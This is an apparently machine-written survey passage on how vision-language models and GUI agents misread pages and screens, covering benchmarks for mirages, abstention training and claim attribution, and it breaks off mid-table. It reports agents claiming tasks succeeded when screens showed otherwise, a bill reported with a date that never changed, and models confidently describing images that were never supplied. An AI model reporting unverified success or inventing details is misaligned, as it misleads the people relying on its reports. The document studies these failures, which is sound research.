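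A judge model was a poor substitute. Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page with two transcripts and asked which was better. It usually preferred a correct transcript to a faulty one, but when both contained errors, it preferred the one with the more severe error 29 percent of the time. When two transcripts differed only in harmless ways, it often still preferred one. The test was small, with one page per kind of error and one judgement per comparison, and they note that a better prompt or another model might improve the results.

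ParseBench-2 also separated systems that the older measure had scored equally. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a table of percentages, while LlamaParse Agentic Plus transcribed the page correctly. The older measure gave both transcripts 98.6, but ParseBench-2 gave Mistral's 58.7 and LlamaParse's 100.

LlamaParse Agentic Plus had the highest overall score of the 44 configurations tested, 90.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best general-purpose VLM, with 85.7, and the best open-weight model scored 77.1. LlamaIndex makes both LlamaParse and the benchmark, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Charts account for about 70 percent of the gap between LlamaParse and Claude, which scored 92.6 and 74.1 on them. Claude was ahead on ordinary text (92.7 to 90.3) and almost level on tables (94.1 to 94.6). Forms were difficult for both, with LlamaParse scoring 81.8 and Claude 77.8.

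An overall score can still hide a specific weakness. The pages chosen for strikethrough make up one sixteenth of the formatting score, which makes up one sixth of the total. If an otherwise perfect system dropped every strikethrough on those pages, it would lose about five points on formatting and less than one point overall. A law firm choosing a system would learn more from the detected errors, which the benchmark reports alongside the scores.

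The researchers set the severity levels by their own judgement and haven't yet tested whether the scores predict problems in later use. Some of these judgements depend on the task. They write that turning 1,250 into 1250 should carry no penalty, and their rules for forms follow this, but their rules for text and tables count missing commas as a minor error. Both are reasonable because a payment system needs only the value, while a literal transcript should keep the comma.

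The treatment of abstention matters more. If a form contains a value and the transcript marks it as illegible, the error is major and lowers the cap half as much as a wrong value would. On an otherwise perfect form, guessing therefore lowers the cap less on average than abstaining whenever the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right. That threshold may be acceptable for a search index, but it is too low for a bank account number.

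Doulcet and colleagues record errors separately from their penalties, so users can change the penalties without running the systems again. If the penalty were 50 points for a wrong value and still 5 for marking a value illegible, guessing would improve a system's expected score only if the guess were more than 90 percent likely to be correct.

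## How agents misread screens and act on the error

When a transcript contains a wrong digit, a reader can still compare it with the page, but an agent working on a screen acts on its reading immediately. Its action changes what the next screenshot shows, so one misread control can affect every later step of a task.

### What makes a screenshot different from a page

Most of the meaning of a printed page is in its words and numbers, but much of a screen's meaning is in its controls. The only signs that a switch is off may be a grey background and a knob on the left. The selected tab may differ from the others by a thin line, and a disabled button may just look paler. The language prior helps little in reading these marks, as with the tick boxes on forms. The labels beside them are often small, and shrinking a large screenshot makes them even smaller.

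A screenshot also leaves out whatever lies below the window, and a pop-up may cover the button the agent needs. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write a screenshot as

o_t = R(s_t)

where s_t is the full state of the computer, including its files and clipboard, and R draws the visible part. Different states can produce nearly identical images. A saved file and an unsaved one, for example, may differ by a single character in the title bar.

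The screen can also change between the screenshot and the model's action, for instance when a page finishes loading or a notification appears. Pillai and colleagues tested how well models follow changes on a screen by asking them to order three shuffled screenshots of office work. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the models had to exclude it. The best scores were about 65 percent on both kinds of set. Models often repeated the order in which they received the images. Because the screenshots could be minutes apart, the test measures how well a model follows a workflow more than whether it notices a small change.

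The text description of the graphical user interface (GUI) that some agents receive may also be out of date. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited such descriptions to contradict the image. In one case, the highlighted control was labeled "Reservations" in the image but "Budget Truck" in the description. For cases that a model read correctly from the image alone, they measured how often it switched to the false description when given both.

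GPT-5.4 read 93 percent of 120 web examples correctly from the image, but in 51 percent of those it followed the page's conflicting description instead. The four open models did so in 30 to 75 percent. On real web pages whose descriptions had become outdated without any editing, the open models gave the outdated value in up to 88 percent of cases. The effect was strongest for text. For icons and types of control, the more capable models mostly followed the image. Relying on the description can be reasonable, since it is usually right and contains the exact text. But the models had to choose one value, whereas an agent in real use could report the conflict or take a new screenshot.

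### From one misread switch to a false report

Suppose a company asks an agent to turn on "Second approval for payments over $5,000" and then enter an invoice for $7,250. The switch is off, but the agent reads it as on.

| Step | What the screen shows | What the agent believes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The switch is off | Second approval is already on | Leaves the switch alone |
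| 2 | No "Settings saved" message | There was nothing to save | Opens the invoice form |
| 3 | A correctly completed form | A second person will check the payment | Submits the invoice |
| 4 | "Payment scheduled" | The payment is waiting for approval | Reports success |

The agent misreads a control only in step 1. The missing message in step 2 could have exposed the error, but its absence fits the agent's existing assumption. In step 4 the screen contradicts that assumption, and the agent interprets the message to match it. The agent would pass a test that checks only whether it entered the invoice.

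Claude Opus 4.6 made a comparable error in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 106 tasks in real business software. The agent had to create a company customer, Arcturus Digital, but it also filled in the name of a contact, Elena Vasquez. The menu for the customer's display name offered only versions of her name, and the software created her as an individual customer, with the company as an extra detail. One step later, the agent recorded that it had created "Arcturus Digital", then attached two invoices and a payment to the record. Fifty-two steps after that, it saw a report listing "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000 and took this as confirmation.

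The customer record was worth only one of the task's 33 points, but four later checks depended on it, so the agent lost ten points for the error. The agent probably misunderstood the form as much as it misread it. The scoring was also strict, because the amounts were in the system, though under the wrong name.

When Zhang and colleagues introduced one false description at the first step of live tasks, agents recovered in at most 3 percent of cases.

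### Misreading, misclicking and assuming success

In the example, the switch could also have stayed off because the agent read it correctly but clicked the switch below it, or because the agent clicked the right switch but didn't notice that the change hadn't been saved. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of why GUI agents fail, therefore counts a failure as a misreading only if the agent's response or action shows that it believed something different from what was visible.

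In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on switches and tick boxes in phone apps. They paired each screenshot with one instruction that required a click and another that asked for the state the control was already in. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each correct less than 40 percent of the time. When a click was necessary, they almost always chose to click but hit the right place only about 20 percent of the time, so much of their problem was locating the control. Newer models may do better.

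The small open models often clicked a control regardless of its current state. OS-Atlas-7B clicked in 64 percent of the cases in which it should have done nothing. The opposite error, leaving alone a control it should have changed, occurred in only 1.3 percent of cases. After Wu and colleagues trained the model to state the current and desired settings and compare them, unnecessary clicks fell to 3.5 percent, while wrongly leaving a control alone rose to 4.2 percent. This is a large improvement overall, but the error that increased is harder to notice because the agent takes no action that a log would record.

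The trained models scored about 96 percent on choosing whether to click, which probably overstates their accuracy. Two VLMs labelled the controls, and a manual check found that 91 percent of their on-or-off labels were right. A model that read every control correctly would have scored about 91 percent, so the trained models had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes.

An agent that finds the right control may still set it incorrectly. *FineState-Bench* (2026) separately scores whether an agent locates a control, interacts with it and reaches the exact state. The highest average success rate for reaching the exact state through the interaction was 22.8 percent.

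In another *SaaS-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a bill dated 20 March 2026 and wrongly assumed it had succeeded. At step 124 it correctly noticed that the bill was dated 19 March and planned to fix it. By step 165 its notes listed the bill as complete, and at step 210 it reported a bill "dated 2026-03-20", although the date had never changed. It needed to open the saved bill again. Sharper vision would not have helped, because the agent had read the wrong date correctly.

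This final claim contradicts what the agent had seen. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes contradictions like this from fabrications, such as a price that appears in no screenshot. Answers that no visited page supports raise the wider problem of tracing claims to evidence.

### How often commercial agents check their work

Commercial agents now do well on short tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, whose desktop tasks rarely involve more than two applications. Pillai and colleagues report that the best system completed only 20.6 percent of the 108 longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Agents often skipped the checks that these tasks depended on and spent less than 7 percent of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors.

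On *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9 percent of the available points but completed only 3.8 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 earned 43.8 percent and completed 1.9 percent. Misreading is probably not the main reason for these low scores, since most failed checks involved records the agents never created, and wrong values were less common. Both models came out in April 2026, so current ones may score higher.

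The most direct evidence that agents overlook visible failures comes from robot control. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. A separate judge examined their false claims of success using only the final camera frames that the agent had already received.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the judge recognised from those frames | 70.2% | 80.9% |
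| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a fresh context, so the model could recognise most of the failures when asked, even though the agent had reported success. Telling an agent when an individual action had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of success only from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, partly because every action can succeed while the task as a whole fails. Camera images differ from screenshots, but the same check was missing when the agent left the wrong date on the bill.

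### HalluClear

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, sorted the failures of GUI agents into eight types of hallucination.

| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Screen state | The agent misjudges the whole screen, for instance by acting before a page has loaded |
| Perception | Element existence | It clicks a "back" arrow that isn't there |
| Perception | Element attribute | It mistakes what a control does or how it works, such as tapping a slider that it should drag |
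| Perception | Element relation | It mistakes where something is, such as aiming for a button but tapping empty space |
| Reasoning | Instruction | It opens the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Reasoning | Context | It contradicts the task's history, the permitted actions or its own reasoning |
| Reasoning | Logic | Its conclusion doesn't follow from its earlier steps |
| Reasoning | Fact | It invents outside knowledge that it lacks |

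They call an action a hallucination if the agent prefers it to the best available action and

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

In this definition, s is the information the agent has, a is its action, a* is the best action given that information, Q is the expected result and δ is a tolerance. The definition excludes errors the agent could not have avoided with what it knew. It also covers more than false claims about the image, because ignoring an instruction counts even if the agent read the screen correctly. Nobody can calculate Q for a real phone task, so expert judgement takes its place.

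Detection has three stages. First, the researchers labelled agents' failed responses by hand, giving each up to three error types. They kept some valid responses that differ from the reference answer, such as using the phone's Back button instead of the on-screen arrow, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by checking whether a response matched the reference. Second, they tested possible judge models on these examples. Gemini 3 Flash gave an acceptable label 81 percent of the time, Seed-1.8 69 percent and Qwen3-VL Plus 60 percent. Third, these judges assessed the agents' responses to a shared set of queries that often cause errors.

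The judges also influenced the labels used to test them. When several judges' answers differed from a label, the researchers reviewed it and sometimes changed it to match the judges' answer. This can correct mistakes, but it may also make the judges look more accurate than they are.

To reduce hallucinations, Jin and colleagues trained three open models with about 7 billion parameters each on 9,000 samples, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The models learned to describe the screen, relate it to the task, choose an action and check that the action matched their reasoning. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge classified as hallucinated before and after training.

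| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5 → 25.0 | 56.6 → 24.5 | 56.7 → 26.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5 → 21.3 | 39.0 → 23.0 | 41.8 → 22.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3 → 21.7 | 38.5 → 21.6 | 40.2 → 23.0 |

The improvement was large with all three judges, but its size varied. For GUI-Owl, the reduction was 33 points with Gemini as the judge and 16 with Seed. The rates would be lower in ordinary use because the queries were chosen to be difficult.

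The structured reasoning accounted for part of the gain. When Qwen2.5-VL went through the same two training stages without structured reasoning, its rate, as measured with Gemini, fell only to 35.8 percent. However, the reward depends on the format of the response and the correctness of the action, not on whether the description of the screen is true.

### Training an agent to back out

In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent to stop when the screen doesn't support the next step. They required each action to follow from the current screen and instruction, and to match the agent's written reasoning.

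One test uses steps with known correct actions and removes the justification for those actions. Each of these "traps" either covers or alters part of the screen or replaces the instruction with one for a different app. In one trap, the "Install" button for Microsoft Outlook is missing, and an agent that relies on habit taps where the button would normally be. The right response is to go back, return to the home screen or end the task. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, responded correctly to 28.3 percent of the traps with a changed instruction but only 5.1 percent of those with a changed screen.

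The first training stage used worked examples of ordinary steps and traps. The second used GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, with the reward

r = 0.85 R_action + 0.15 R_consistency

R_action is zero for the wrong type of action and gives partial credit for a click near the target. R_consistency uses simple rules to compare the reasoning with the action, so an agent that writes "type the name" and then clicks a button scores poorly.

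Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards, because every advantage is zero. Identical rewards are common with traps, where pressing Back is either right or wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore add two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, when calculating the group's mean and spread. If all eight attempts score 0, the mean becomes 0.1, and under their settings each attempt gets an advantage of about −0.38, compared with about +0.38 if all eight score 1.

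| | Success on traps | Success on ordinary steps | Missed abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.9% | 60.4% | 57.8% | 5.2% |
| After the first stage | 71.2% | 60.6% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| After the second stage | 80.2% | 65.6% | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The worked examples produced most of the improvement on traps. They also doubled needless abstentions, but the second stage reversed that increase. Switching to GRPO added only about two points on traps. Training without any traps gave 67.1 percent on ordinary steps, 1.5 points higher than training with them.

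When the researchers rewarded only consistency, the agent chose the right type of action in 98 percent of traps but in only 6 percent of ordinary steps, apparently because it had learned to back out of almost everything.

The drawbacks were much greater when Hu and colleagues trained the agent on one of their two source datasets and tested it on the other.

| Training → test data | Success on traps, before → after | Success on ordinary steps, before → after |
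|---|---|---|
| AITZ → AndroidControl | 16.8% → 51.7% | 61.5% → 50.7% |
| AndroidControl → AITZ | 7.5% → 76.7% | 53.3% → 35.1% |

The study describes the method as transferable because the second stage improved on the first in both tests. But in both tests, the trained agent did worse than the starting model on ordinary steps. At these rates, training would raise the overall success rate only if traps made up more than about 21 to 24 percent of steps, which is probably far more than in most phone tasks. Training could still be worthwhile if acting on a trap does much more harm than failing an ordinary step. These training results all come from one open model with 8 billion parameters, and neither this study nor *HalluClear* tests a commercial agent.

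## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Hu and colleagues removed a button from a screenshot to see whether a phone agent would tap the empty space where the button had been. Answers about documents can be tested the same way. A tester removes, swaps or edits the image, asks the question again and compares the two answers. This can show whether the image influenced the answer, which nobody can tell from the original image and answer alone.

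### What an edited invoice total reveals

Suppose an invoice has a printed total of $1,250. A tester changes that figure to $6,250, leaves the rest of the page alone and asks the model for the total again.

| Answer after the edit | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| $6,250 | The answer depends on the printed total |
| $6,250, with a note that the lines add up to $1,250 | The model read the total and checked it against the lines |
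| $6,750 | The answer depends on the image, but the model misread a digit |
| $1,250 | The answer doesn't depend on the printed total; the model may have added up the lines, found the figure in the user's message or guessed |
| "The total is illegible" | The edit damaged the print, or the model abstained needlessly |

An edit to the image has to change the correct answer. If the question is whether the invoice total is below $5,000, changing the total to $1,750 tests nothing, because "below" is still correct. The tester should also repeat the question with the unedited invoice, since some models' answers vary even when the invoice is the same. With an agent, the tester has to make the edit before the task starts, so that every screenshot and crop shows the same figure.

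Removing the image shows what the model can answer from the question alone and whether it reports that the image is missing. Swapping the image for a different one is closer to a real office mistake. If the question names one supplier and the attached invoice comes from another, the model should point out the mismatch instead of giving the wrong company's total.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express a model's dependence on the image as

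G = E[ KL( P(· | Q, V) ‖ P(· | Q, V′) ) ]

Q is the question, V and V′ are two images that could accompany it, and KL measures how much the distribution of answers differs between them. G is zero only if the answers never change with the image. A high G doesn't mean the answers are right, because a model that misreads every total also changes its answers with the image.

### Describing images that don't exist

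*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reports what leading models do when the image is missing. It uses "mirage" for a response that describes or relies on a nonexistent image without any sign of uncertainty, and "hallucination" only for invented details about a real input. Under *OmniHallu*'s broader definition, a mirage is also a hallucination.

Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including medical scans, number plates and handwriting. Each question refers to an image, but the models receive only the text. GPT-5 then judges whether each response mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty, and

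mirage rate = 100% − percentage of responses that do either

Without an image, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent. An instruction meant to keep a model faithful to the image can thus make it invent details more often when the image is missing.

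Some of the invented details were text. Gemini 3 Pro read a nonexistent license plate as "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. When asked to transcribe a missing handwritten note, it invented a reminder about the expiry date on some milk, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro invented an apology. Someone who received only the transcript would have no reason to suspect a failed upload. Models noticed missing images more often in their companies' own chat apps than through the developer interface, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed this advantage.

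### How much accuracy survives without images

A mirage can still contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues measured how often this happens with

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Four models tested on six benchmarks of questions about medical images, academic subjects and videos kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent.

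The mirage score does not correct for chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 70 percent of them correctly with the scans could get 50 percent by guessing without them, which gives a mirage score of 71 percent. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies better shows what a model can infer from the text. The next table shows this correction for MicroVQA, a benchmark of five-option questions about microscope images, where chance is 20 percent.

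| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, on every benchmark, each model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1 without images, and adding them raised the score by 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 37.9 without images, and adding them raised the score by 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that this model relied on images more than the headline average implies.

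To show how well a model can answer from the questions alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading VLMs and scored more than 10 percent above radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote questions and answers, which would be useless for reading a real X-ray.

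When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, with reasons, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the guesses were worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equal in two. The researchers infer that a model exploits hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if an image were present. That is one possible explanation, but the result comes from a single model, and asking for reasons may also have changed its answers. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

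### B-Clean and the role of luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to compare models on questions that need the image. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models answer the rest with images. The table gives the models' accuracy on the full benchmark and on the remaining questions.

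| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. They now differ by about ten questions on the first and five on the second, too few to establish which model is better. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative than the swap.

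B-Clean also removes questions that a model guessed by luck. On five-option questions, three independent random guessers would remove

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

of the benchmark, and ten would remove 89 percent. For MicroVQA, three random guessers would remove about 508 questions, compared with the 802 that B-Clean actually removed. Luck can't explain everything, because two of the three models scored more than twice the chance level without images. But a high removal rate is not a measure of how many questions are flawed.

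The overlap between the models' correct blind answers helps distinguish luck from flawed questions. If a question's wording reveals the answer, several models should get it right. On MMMU-Pro, 15 percent of the questions would have remained if the models' successes were independent, but B-Clean kept 25 percent, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions. On MicroVQA, independence would have left 21 percent, and B-Clean kept 23 percent. The successes there overlapped little more than chance would predict, which suggests luck or weak clues spread over many questions rather than a distinct group that any model could answer blind.

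GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. A random guesser would score this low about one time in twenty, but random guessing is a poor comparison because of how the questions were selected. B-Clean had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image, so repeating its earlier answers would have scored zero. The low score therefore suggests that the model often kept a wrong answer favoured by the text, even when given the image.

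On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 got about 185 more questions right with images than without, so this result doesn't show that it can't use them. The remaining questions are probably also harder in other ways. The published totals imply that, with images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered at least 43 percent of the questions that it had missed without them but a Gemini model had guessed. On the questions that no model had guessed, it got only 15 percent right. Some of those may need finer visual detail, and some may have a wrong reference answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models outside the group.

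### Fluent descriptions and blind guesses

A detailed description of the image in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model used the image, because models can write similar descriptions without one. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without images. GPT-5, for example, produced a radiology report with the standard headings for an X-ray that nobody had supplied.

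Unpredictable details are better evidence that a model read the page than predictable ones. If a model's reasoning includes the invoice number 40718, which appears on the page and nowhere in the prompt, the model almost certainly read it there. Its answer about the approval limit could still come from the language prior, and changing the total on the page would test that.

Blind accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 95 of 100 invoices are below the approval limit. One model reads every total correctly but answers "below the limit" when it receives no image, so it scores 100 percent with images and 95 percent without, for a mirage score of 95 percent. Another model ignores the images and always answers "below the limit", so it scores 95 percent both times, for a mirage score of 100 percent. The mirage scores are nearly equal, but if a tester edits every total to the other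 side of the limit, the first model changes all 100 answers and the second changes none.

Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. Their results show that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of visual understanding.

### OpenAI's test with deleted images

OpenAI had published a similar test seven months earlier, in which it deleted every image from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), its earlier reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI says reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because it earns them a high reward in training.

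OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the remedy. OpenAI trained the model on tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Because the test resembles this training, GPT-5's low rate may not carry over to other prompts. GPT-5 also produced the invented X-ray report.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives separate results for prompts that demand a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer", and for more lenient prompts.

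| Prompts with the image deleted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI partly blames the strict prompts, because GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over abstaining. But the rate also rose on lenient prompts, so the format can't be the only cause. Software that extracts data from documents usually requires a strict format, such as an amount and nothing else. A developer can reduce the conflict by allowing a value such as "not visible". The deception tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) use prompts representative of ordinary traffic. Deleted images are probably rare in such traffic, so those tests provide little evidence about this failure.

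### Wrong images and newer models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2026 models on questions from ten fields, including scanned documents and infographics. It paired each question with the correct image and with three invalid ones: a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The paper's mirage rate is the share of all trials in which a model answers despite an invalid image, so a model that always answers scores 75 percent. The table converts these rates to a share of the invalid-image trials.

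| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |

Asking for a classification first seems to help these models a great deal, but part of the drop may arise because the two columns measure different things. For the first column, a judge model was given only the response and checked it for uncertainty, so a response that accurately described the wrong image could count as a mirage. The second column counts how often a model labelled an invalid image as related to the question.

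Ahmed and colleagues built a judge that also receives a caption of the image given to the model. It does not count a response as a mirage if the response points out the problem or describes what the wrong image shows. Across ten open models, mirage rates were 45 to 88 percent with this judge, compared with 70 to 98 percent with a judge that received only the text. Both judges still overcounted mirages. In a sample of 420 responses, human reviewers agreed with about 60 percent of the mirages flagged by the judge with captions and 48 percent of those flagged by the text-only judge.

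Results also depend on the kind of wrong image used. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after Ahmed and colleagues trained it to decline to answer, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
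| Correct | Needless abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training almost eliminated mirages on blank images but left many on wrong images from the same field. An office is more likely to attach the wrong invoice than an unrelated photograph, so testing with blank pages alone would give too favourable a result. Training also led to needless abstentions, at rates ranging from 3.5 to 25 percent across the four runs.

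### Why ordinary training allows models to ignore images

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way VLMs learn. Training lowers a loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answers. They compare the lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image with the lowest for one that sees only the question:

L_blind − L_reader = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the uncertainty about the answer A, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If 95 percent of invoices are below the approval limit, the image adds at most 0.29 bits to a yes-or-no question about the limit, so training gives the model little reason to read the total. If the question asks for the exact total and 1,000 totals are equally likely, the image adds about 10 bits, and a model that can't see the image does far worse. Across the ten fields Ahmed and colleagues tested,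 images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points.

Ordinary training data also contain no examples of how to respond to a missing or mismatched image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, without such examples, the model answers as if it had received the most likely image for the question. This would explain why a mirage looks like a typical answer.

Their training experiments support the second part of this account. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with correct images raised its mirage rate from 45 to 96 percent. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate above 90 percent on wrong ones. Training with examples of refusing unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 77 percent. Training on correct images, blank images and both kinds of wrong images lowered it to 6 percent. A company that fine-tunes a model only on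 complete, correctly filed invoices could therefore make it more likely to invent an amount when the invoice is missing.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

Removing the image can't reveal whether a model ignores an image that is present. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in the internal activations of two open models. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property of a response from these activations.

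To decide which responses to call mirages, the researchers asked each question with and without the image. If the two answers were the same and similarly worded, they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If the model, asked without the image, said it couldn't answer, they labelled the response "non-mirage-like". To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where the same image and nearly the same question produced both labels.

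The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B when trained on these matched pairs. Chance is 50 percent.

| Input to the classifier | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the response | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Activations with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Change in activations when the image is added | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The result in the last row is less impressive because the labels depend on whether the response changes when the image is removed, and a probe given the change in activations has almost the same information. In the middle row, which is a fairer test, the probe predicted the labels clearly better than the words of the response did only on VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA.

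The labels are a bigger problem. If a model reads "$1,250" from an invoice but would have guessed the same amount, its answers with and without the image match, so its correct reading could be labeled mirage-like. The probes may therefore detect questions that the model would answer the same way without the image, whether or not it used the image this time. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational.

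They also propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answer from that. To estimate how much the text helps, they use

PHI = log P(a* | Q) − log P(a* | Q_∅)

where a* is the correct answer and Q_∅ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For the smaller model, Ovis2.5-2B, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely than the bare prompt did. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that mirages on VQA-RAD come from imagined images. But a low PHI shows only that the text doesn't favour the correct answer, and the model could still be following a misleading pattern in the text. They present the two causes as a hypothesis and suggest activation patching as one way to test it.

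## Tracing an answer's claims to what the agent saw

Editing an image can show that an answer depends on the image, but not whether every statement in a long answer has support. In claim-level scoring, an evaluator splits the answer into claims, finds the part of the page or screenshot that should support each one, and judges whether it does. For example, the evaluator would split the answer "The total is $1,250, payment is due within 30 days, and the amount is below your $5,000 limit" into three claims.

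| Claim | Where the support should be | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The total is $1,250 | The line marked "Total" | Supported |
| Payment is due within 30 days | A line with payment terms, which this invoice lacks | Unsupported |
| The amount is below the limit | The "Total" line and the user's instructions | Supported by comparison |

The evaluator can report the share of supported claims, here two out of three, or pass the answer only if every claim has support. Long answers are less likely to pass under the all-or-nothing rule because they have more claims.

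### Citing a region of the page

Some benchmarks require the model to find the supporting region itself. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about English and Chinese PDFs that averaged 41 pages. Models had to give an answer along with the page number and bounding-box coordinates for each piece of evidence. An automated pipeline identified the crucial evidence by masking one paragraph, table or figure at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer correctly.

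The usual measure of a cited box is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Recall is the share of crucial elements that a cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. This is a rough measure of support. Suppose the "Total" line of an invoice fills 400 × 50 pixels, with the amount in the last 80 pixels. A box around the whole 400 × 150 block of totals contains the evidence but fails, with an IoU of 0.33. A box around the first 300 pixels of the line leaves out the amount but passes, with an IoU of 0.75.

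Ma and colleagues therefore also use a judge model, which gives one mark from 0 to 5 for the answer (Ans) and another for how well the cited regions support it (Rel). Their main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), counts a response only if

Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

The table shows results for five models, with the average answer mark converted to a scale of 100.

| Model | Answer mark | Recall | SAA |
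|---|---|---|---|
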